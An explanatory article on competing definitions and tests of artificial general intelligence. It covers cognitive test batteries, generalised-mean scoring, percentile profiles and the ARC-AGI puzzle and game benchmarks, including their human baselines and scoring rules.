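# Human-level ability or economic impact: how to judge whether AGI has been reached

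## What a declaration of AGI claims, and the kinds of test proposed for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, might be a program that can only play chess. Declaring that AGI has arrived means claiming that an existing system has this breadth. People who study the question disagree about whether any system does, and much of their disagreement is about which test to use. Researchers, companies and forecasters have proposed many tests, but none is generally accepted.

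A declaration of AGI need not rest on a test. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read this as a claim about history that would become obvious only in retrospect. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in Brockman's remarks. Such a claim gives outsiders little to check, unlike a claim that a named system reached a stated score under stated conditions.

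### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation where people would otherwise have to think. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a factory or planning a battle. The earliest known definition therefore combines two standards, comparison with the human mind and usefulness at work, while later writers have tended to choose one or the other.

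Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term some years afterwards. He also had a reservation about the word "general", since he thought every real system would handle some kinds of problem better than others and none would ever be totally general. If he is right, generality is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much of it is enough to count as AGI.

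Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that existing language models already qualified as AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view generality is separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator's superhuman arithmetic doesn't make it general, and an early language model could be general while barely articulate.

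"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) accepts the distinction but rejects the conclusion. It requires both breadth and performance, and a model that attempts any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong does not perform well enough. The paper compares nine definitions, and its objections to them help explain why no test has prevailed. In the best-known test, Alan Turing's, a person exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The paper considers this insufficient because modern models pass some versions of the test, and it often shows mainly how easy people are to fool. The paper also rejects consciousness as a criterion, because scientists have no agreed method of detecting it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a film and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Failing some of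 these may show that a system is not AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is.

### Four choices behind every test

Anyone who proposes a test has to decide what it measures, whom to compare the system with, how well the system must do, and what conditions the system works under. The example of a household tax return, which uses invented figures, shows how much depends on each choice.

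Suppose a system fills in 100 tax returns from typed summaries of each family's income and gets 8 of them wrong. Its *error rate*, the share of attempts that fail on a stated set of tasks, is 8%. Ordinary adults doing their own returns get 15% wrong, and accountants 3%, so the system is more accurate than the public but less accurate than professionals. Whether that counts as human-level depends on the *comparison group*, the people the tester measures the system against.

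The *threshold* is the score or amount at which AGI would count as reached under a proposal. The same system, tested on the same forms, passes if it must do at least as well as ordinary adults but fails if 95 returns in 100 must be correct.

If the tester measures something closer to an accountant's job, the system might receive a shoebox of receipts from a client who forgets to mention a second job. Its error rate might then rise to 30%, worse than either group of people. If the system instead gets the typed summaries, along with tax software and time for a second check, its error rate might fall to 2%, better than the accountants'. But if each return then costs $900 in computing, hardly any families will pay for it, and a tester who cares about paid work has reason not to pass the system.

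The published proposals differ on what to measure. Morris and colleagues include mental tasks but not physical ones, and they require what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Marcus's list includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which needs a robot body.

It is hard to choose which people to compare a system with. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating a randomly selected person is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is judged against that of fluent, literate people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that refer to a typical human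 worker, a well-educated adult, and the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. No individual human meets the last standard. Even matching the median skilled adult is demanding if a system must do so in most fields at once, since a good translator is seldom also a good tax lawyer.

Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI by how a system compares with skilled adults on most mental tasks. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while superintelligence outperforms everybody. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI because one requires the 50th percentile and the other the 99th. They can also disagree about what counts as "most", since a system that reaches the required level on 55% of tasks and one that reaches it on 95% would both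 seem to qualify.

The conditions of a test get less attention than they deserve. A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness that discards the model's reasoning after each move, and the same model scored 99.9% in a harness that lets it keep that reasoning. A person playing the game would remember the last move, which is a reason to prefer the higher score, but the standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies.

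Human scores depend on conditions too. One reader of Todd's essay objected that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without them, and better still with mathematical software. "Human level" is therefore undefined until the tester states which tools people may use and for how long. Some people also hold that current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right harness, the software around the model, which nobody has built yet. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that AGI does not exist until that software does. This reply is persuasive against the claim that AGI exists today, but less so against a forecast that AGI is close.

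Current systems have abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. This *uneven profile*, which people in the field often call "jagged", makes all four choices matter more. Before Astra's release, Todd observed that models knew more languages than any human and could finish coding tasks several hours long, yet did worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Astra's results look uneven as well. Business Standard reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, alongside the near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The two percentages are on different scales, so the gap between them is only a hint of unevenness.

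When an AI system is much better at some abilities than others, a tester who averages its scores and a tester who sets a minimum for each ability can reach opposite verdicts. For example, a system might complete every tax form perfectly but be unable to hold a telephone conversation with the tax office. Its average score may be excellent, but it could not run an accountant's practice alone.

### Parity on tests and success in the world

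Most proposals belong to one of two families. The first requires a system to match people on tests, and it takes two main forms. Some researchers assemble a battery of mental tasks, covering abilities such as memory, reasoning and perception, and compare the system's results with those of a chosen group of people. Others put less weight on existing skills and measure how efficiently a system learns something new, as ARC-AGI-3 does, because training can give a system many separate skills without the ability to learn others. Evaluators can run both kinds of test before a system is sold or deployed, and others can repeat them. Morris and colleagues favour this approach in one important respect, which is that they want a demonstration of ability to be enough, whether or not anyone uses the system. They also warn that tests that are easy to score may miss the skills people would value in an AGI.

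The second family judges a system by what it achieves in the world. OpenAI's charter sets the standard as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while other proposals look for a measurable change in the whole economy. A survival test gives the system limited money or a limited number of attempts in an open environment, and the system fails if it runs out before it succeeds. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed something between an earnings test and a survival test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. A system can hardly pass by memorising answers, because customers and competitors behave unpredictably. But a profit is weak evidence of generality, because a narrow trading program might also make one. Judging a system by the work it does can instead underestimate its abilities. Morris and colleagues point out that a system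 may be technically capable of a valuable job but never do it, for legal or social reasons.

### Why the choice of test matters

OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, which relies on documents reported by The Information. A system could match people at every mental task and still fall short of that figure. Brockman has since said that the term AGI no longer affects the agreement, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

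Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is strange, since occupations consist of tasks, and it is a reason to distrust any date given without the exact question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where the criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions, the central estimate in early 2026 was about 2033.

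A declaration of AGI may come too late to be useful for safety planning. Some researchers use "AGI" to mean the point at which extreme risks begin, but Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities may come before AGI under any definition. The example of Astra supports their argument. OpenAI says the model crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in the company's own safety framework, but its launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. A safety plan that waited for such a claim would have missed the crossing of that threshold. For this reason, several leading developers tie their safeguards to specific dangerous abilities instead.

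For governments, the definition of AGI affects a wider set of decisions. In 2024 wargames, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what systems can do, even before they are widely deployed, whereas labour and education policy can wait for signs of change in the economy.

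## The case for matching an educated adult across a battery of mental abilities

People are the only known example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century learning to measure their mental abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose using the same kind of measurement on machines. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility is the range of things the adult can do and proficiency is how well they do them. They score AI systems against this standard from 0% to 100%, with AGI at 100%.

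The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the test. They want to measure mental ability, and they leave out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. They also exclude physical skills, and they do not claim that the AGI score predicts how much work AI will automate. They use separate names for other milestones, which might come before or after AGI. "Replacement AI", for example, does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, while "Self-Sustaining AI" can run indefinitely and acquire its own resources.

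### Ten areas of ability

The proposal rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Researchers developed it by giving many different tests to large groups of people and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember lists of numbers well, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, then one memory ability probably accounts for performance on both kinds of list. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with a single general factor at the top. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow its design.

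Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten areas from the broad abilities and give each one 10% of the total. The table shows their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Area (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
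| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
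| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper deliberately weights all areas equally. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight, but the paper expresses doubt that this holds for AI systems. It acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable and would change the total.

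Their doubt about reasoning applies more widely. The CHC theory describes how abilities vary *among people*, and a short test of a person is informative because human abilities tend to occur together. An adult who passes a biology exam can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before, so examiners don't check, but a language model can pass the exam and remember nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore test the narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few general tasks. This is sensible, although it can't show that the ten areas are the natural way to divide a machine's abilities.

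### How a system earns points

Each area consists of narrower abilities, most worth 1 to 4 points. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, because a developer can train a model on questions that closely resemble a published set. The paper names some existing question sets, but a good result on one is usually necessary but not sufficient. Evaluators should also reword questions or write similar ones to see whether the system still succeeds. Anyone can grade by hand, and two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

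The pass marks include exam grades, human percentiles and error rates. For science, a system earns full marks with the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students can take for university credit. For induction, it solves puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and supplies the missing piece. It earns nothing below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th and 2 points from the 90th. It attempts the puzzles both as pictures and as verbal descriptions, so induction is worth 4 points in total. The puzzles are not public. A system earns another 4 points if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz, with internet search switched off.

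The tests that both models failed completely are those of long-term memory storage. An evaluator presents information in one session and asks about it in a new one, so that the system can't reread the earlier conversation. In many of the tests, the system goes through 48 hours' worth of other experience in between. It might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, reproduce a phone number, or name the items in a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. In other tests, a user states a preference, such as how to sign off emails to a partner, and the evaluator checks after a week's worth of experience whether the system follows it without a reminder.

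A system that passes everything scores 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues equate with AGI. They reason that the battery covers the abilities that make up human cognition according to CHC, so a system that passed every test would at least match an educated adult in each of them. This conclusion depends on how well the tests represent those abilities, and they concede that their knowledge tests are selective and that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

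*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that assesses competing definitions of AGI, praises this approach for naming its comparison group precisely. But the pass marks don't consistently match that group. Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs set the mark at human-level accuracy, about 85% to 88%, and tests of verbal fluency set it at the level of a typical well-educated adult. But a top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who took it, and full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, which many well-educated adults never studied. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every tested area, not simply someone with a degree. Many graduates would score below 100%, so that score is a higher bar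 than the one-sentence definition.

The same assessment also finds it unclear whether a system can pass by responding well to prompts or must also act on its own initiative. Most of the battery consists of questions and instructions, which suggests that responding is enough. A reader who expects an educated adult to notice what needs doing might not accept that.

### What the scores show, and how old they are

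GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which was released about two and a half years earlier. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and it scored points in three areas where GPT-4 had scored zero. (The total for GPT-5 is 58% in another version of the paper, which some later work uses.) But its scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed were the same as GPT-4's. Both models could recall much of what they had learned in training, but they often invented facts and could retain almost nothing from one session to the next.

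Developers have found ways around these gaps, and Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A user can paste a collection of program files into a model's prompt so that the model doesn't have to remember them. A search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks's team objects that long prompts take a lot of computing and stop working once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated detail. They also argue that looking up documents can't replace a memory that builds up through experience.

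It is debatable how much such workarounds should count against a system. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that answers correctly by reading notes it wrote in an earlier session has done what a person with a diary does. The rules for the memory tests forbid external tools such as internet search, but don't specify whether a file of the system's own notes counts as one. Up to 10 points could depend on the answer, and the question is now practical because some harnesses keep notes for a model.

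Nobody has published scores on this battery for the models of 2026. In August 2026, the project website maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores, readers can't tell how close the latest systems came. The 57% figure is for a model that is more than a year old, so citing it as the current distance to AGI would be a mistake.

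The nearest substitute is a different test, from *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which estimates the abilities of several systems on eight dimensions, with two models from Google's Gemini 3 series scoring highest overall. The systems differ much more in their overall level than in their relative strengths and weaknesses. Memory for facts, language and social understanding are among the strongest dimensions in nearly all of them, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects are among the weakest. These results can't be converted into an AGI score, but they suggest that models can improve overall while remaining uneven.

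### What matching a human error rate requires

Showing that a system performs as well as people requires good data on human performance, and many tests have little. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize existing efforts, including work by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose a procedure for making such comparisons.

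People and systems should do the same tasks under the same conditions, with identical instructions, response formats and tools. If a system looks up answers online during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches, and comparing its score with that of people working from memory is meaningless. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including their built-in tools, because people will use them in that form. They accept that this makes some tests hard to interpret and ask evaluators to at least give human participants the same tools.

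The human participants should be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This is a lower standard than "well-educated" usually implies, and much lower than a top grade in calculus. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen the answers, and should vary in format and difficulty, including some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.

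Chance can also hide a difference between a system and people, so finding none on a short test is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose that people fail 5% of items on average, and a system fails 5 items out of 100. The error rates look equal, but with so few items the system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so it might fail twice as often as people do. If it fails 100 items out of 2,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. The human average is also an estimate, with its own range. An evaluator who wants to claim parity therefore has to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, perhaps two percentage points, and then use enough items and people to rule out a larger one.

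Burnell and colleagues identify further sources of uncertainty. A system may give very different answers when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. A badly written prompt may lower its score, and a task meant to measure attention may measure something else. Adding more items will not solve this last problem, because it makes the score more precise without changing which ability the test measures.

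Even when a person and a program have the same error rate, the person's errors may be easier to predict. Suppose an accountant and a program each prepare the same 100 tax returns and get 5 wrong. All of the accountant's mistakes are among the 20 returns that involve foreign income or a business partnership. The program's mistakes can occur on any return, including that of a family with one salary and no other income. If these patterns are stable, a firm can catch all the accountant's errors by having a colleague check 20 returns, but it has to check all 100 of the program's, which makes the program much less useful to the firm.

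Evaluators can detect this by reporting errors separately for easy and hard items, with difficulty measured by how many people get each item right. Burnell and colleagues mention a more sophisticated option, item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together. With such a model, a test-taker who solves hard items and fails easy ones stands out as unusual. A single pass mark hides this pattern. For example, one of the marks for common sense in the Hendrycks battery is 85% on questions about everyday physical situations, so a system could pass while failing about one in seven, and those could be questions that nearly every adult would get right.

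### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Averaging across the ten areas causes a similar problem on a larger scale. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that a system could score 90% in total with zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. They advise publishing the full profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average score overstates how general a system is, and that developers should report a stricter figure alongside it. An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but human abilities depend on each other. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, so a severe weakness in one area holds back the others. On this view, a general intelligence has to be at least adequate in every area.

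Fourati puts this into mathematical form with the *generalised mean*. Write each of the ten scores as a fraction between 0 and 1, and call them s₁ to s₁₀. For a chosen number p, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average of the ten scores. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

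Two invented systems illustrate the effect. One scores 57% in all ten areas. The other scores 95% in six areas and zero in four, which also averages 57%. Every version of the mean gives 57% for the even system. For the uneven one, p = ½ lowers the result to 34%, and the geometric mean is zero. The table compares these with Fourati's results for the two OpenAI models, which use the version of the scores that gives GPT-5 58%.

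| Profile | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = ½ | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten areas at 57% (invented) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Six areas at 95%, four at zero (invented) | 57% | 34% | 0% | about 15% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 24% |

GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. Fourati considers even 24% generous, because the scores within each area are averaged in the same way. For example, GPT-5 earned all 6 of its auditory processing points from speech recognition and voice quality, and scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart.

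The 24% figure depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero, but the table gives 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation stable. No fact about GPT-5 determines how small the replacement should be. If it were one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31%, and the coherence-based measure would rise to about 29%.

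The measure is also very sensitive to a single area. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, to 61%, but under the formula its coherence-based score would more than double, to roughly 55%. The 24% therefore largely reflects a zero in one of the ten scores, which is already visible in the profile. The figure could also be far too low for any newer model that can store even a modest amount.

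As evidence that the measure captures something real, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to what two versions of GPT-5 scored on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, about 18% and 10%. This is thin support, because the measure and the puzzles use unrelated scales, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match. The objection to averaging doesn't depend on this comparison, though, since the two invented profiles already show that systems with very little in common could both total 57%.

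### Percentiles, and the fact that people are uneven too

Morris and colleagues avoid averaging by counting tasks. Their grid has performance down the side and generality across the top. Among narrow systems, they rate the chess computer Deep Blue as "Exceptional" and the protein-folding program AlphaFold as "Superhuman". A general system gets the level it reaches on most mental tasks. In September 2023, they judged that the leading language models were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, matching at least the median skilled adult, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models one level lower overall, at "Emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

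Counting tasks can also hide large gaps in ability. If the tasks were spread evenly over ten areas, a system that was excellent in six and hopeless in four could still qualify as having mastered most of them. Morris and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring that a system can learn new skills, but they have no comparable safeguard for other abilities, such as vision. They also describe their placements as approximate, because a firm classification needs a standard set of tasks that does not yet exist.

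The DeepMind framework goes furthest in exposing gaps. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, which overlap only partly with the ten areas of the Hendrycks battery. Both include reasoning and memory. DeepMind's list treats attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) as separate faculties, but not mathematics. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list, to be measured across all the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware. For each faculty, an evaluator calculates the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

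Burnell and colleagues use hypothetical systems to illustrate three patterns that such a profile might show, but give no results for real ones. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to build them.

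Defenders of the average have a good reply to all these stricter rules: no person excels everywhere either. By definition, half of the human sample is below the median in any one faculty, so at least half must fail a requirement to be above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass. They are related, so more would pass, but most people would still fail, and it would be odd to say that a system lacks human-level intelligence because it fails a test that most humans fail.

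This reply is stronger against the geometric mean. A person deaf from birth would score zero on most or all of the auditory tests in the Hendrycks battery. If they scored zero for the whole area, their geometric mean would be zero too, but nobody would conclude that they have no general intelligence, because they can take in information in other ways. So a zero in one of the ten areas can't by itself rule out generality in a machine.

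GPT-5's failure to store memories is harder to excuse. A typical person's weaknesses are milder, since someone who is poor at mathematics can still split a bill and remember the next day who paid. A person who retained nothing from one day to the next could still converse intelligently, but would need constant help to hold a job or run a household. Their employer would have to explain everything again each morning, and Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar complaint about current models.

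The fairest rule may therefore be a minimum for each ability, set at a level nearly all adults reach, with exceptions for abilities whose absence a system can make up for in other ways. None of the four proposals adopts this rule. To apply it, evaluators would need to know which weaknesses stop a system from doing things people can do. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical grounds for expecting all ten of their faculties to matter in practice. For example, a system that can't plan should struggle with long tasks. But they add that researchers have yet to demonstrate these links with real tasks.

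## The case for matching how efficiently people learn something new

A high score on a battery of mental tests doesn't show how a system acquired its abilities, which François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks matters more than the score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can make a program skilled at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or training it on more examples. A program can beat every human at Go after more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, and still be unable to learn a simple card game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

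Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after 10 hands while the other needs 10,000. If they play each other afterward, they look equally good, but anyone choosing a partner for a different new game would want the faster learner. Most AI benchmarks are like that match, because they measure skill but not how much practice it took.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks on this principle. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. The comparison group is ordinary people attempting a task for the first time, so the tasks must not reward university-level or professional knowledge. Such tasks are hard to find and even harder to keep using, because a task is no longer new once developers can train on it.

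### Two generations of puzzles

Chollet released the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules need only very basic ideas, such as symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help.

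Making language models larger hardly helped with these puzzles. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best in 2024 reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason step by step before they answer, made the breakthrough. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier ones. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

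The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from developers training models on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, little in the real test is new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper offers as evidence a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as numbers, and nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC-AGI or linked numbers to colours. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses, so its training had almost certainly included ARC-AGI material.

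This doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score, but it supports Chollet's view that developers can buy skill. It also somewhat undermines his own benchmarks, which he designed to prevent that.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by replacing the puzzles with 135 original games, which it released as ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player isn't told what happens when they meet a guard.

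The grid puzzles mainly tested whether a system could infer a rule from examples it was given. The games also require it to explore, choose a goal, and plan a series of moves that it may have to revise. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine everything the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided resemblances to existing video games. Apart from the opening levels, a computer that presses keys at random should beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

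Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, to limit what a developer can gain by training a model on the public ones.

### Counting moves

A system's score depends on its *action efficiency*, which is how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's documentation gives this rule for each level that the system finishes:

level score = (moves a person needs ÷ moves the AI needs)²

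If a person needs 10 moves, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI moves penalises trial and error. Without squaring, the AI that took 20 moves would still get 50%. An AI that needs fewer moves than the person can earn at most 115% for a level. To save money, the foundation stops official runs when the AI has used five times the human number of moves, so in an official run the third AI would be stopped at 50 moves and score nothing.

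Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the fifth five fifteenths. An AI that matches people on the first four levels but can't finish the last gets ten fifteenths, or about 67%. The total score is the average over all the games.

The total score doesn't distinguish an AI that learns slowly from one that can't learn most of the games at all. An AI could score 25% by finishing every level in twice as many moves as people, or by matching people on a quarter of the games and scoring zero on the rest.

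Only moves that affect the game count, and the AI can reason for any length of time between them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats moves as a stand-in for every resource a learner uses, including time, computing and the risk of a bad choice. Counting moves allows a direct comparison between a person and a machine, but it leaves out how much similar practice the model had in training, which is a large part of what Chollet set out to measure in 2019. The foundation tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for the benchmark, but it can only partly do so because it does not control what goes into a commercial model's training.

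### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation measured human performance in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. According to its technical paper, there were 486 participants, all members of the public not selected for any special ability. The foundation paid them at least $115 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt, no instructions and a 30-minute limit. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

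ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game. A typical participant did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts on each of the 25 public games. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and these were the easier games. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* put the reliable human score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

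At release, ARC Prize advertised a score of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted that the two figures used different scales. The human score of 100% meant only that some people had finished each game, while an AI could score 100% only by matching the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten players. Most participants would have fallen short of 100% by that standard. There was still a very large gap between people who finished two games in five and models that finished almost none.

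In April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player on each level. One reason it gave was that in at least one game, an unlucky choice at the start could rule out the lowest number of moves, however well the player did afterwards. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%, because under the old limit a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100% overall.

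The choice of baseline can change an AI's score considerably. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves, and an AI takes 30. The AI scores (24 ÷ 30)², or 64%, against the second-best player, but 100% against the median player. When the foundation switched from the second-best player to the median, scores rose by only about half a percentage point, because AI models finished very few levels. The new baseline still doesn't represent the average member of the public, because it excludes everyone who failed to finish the level.

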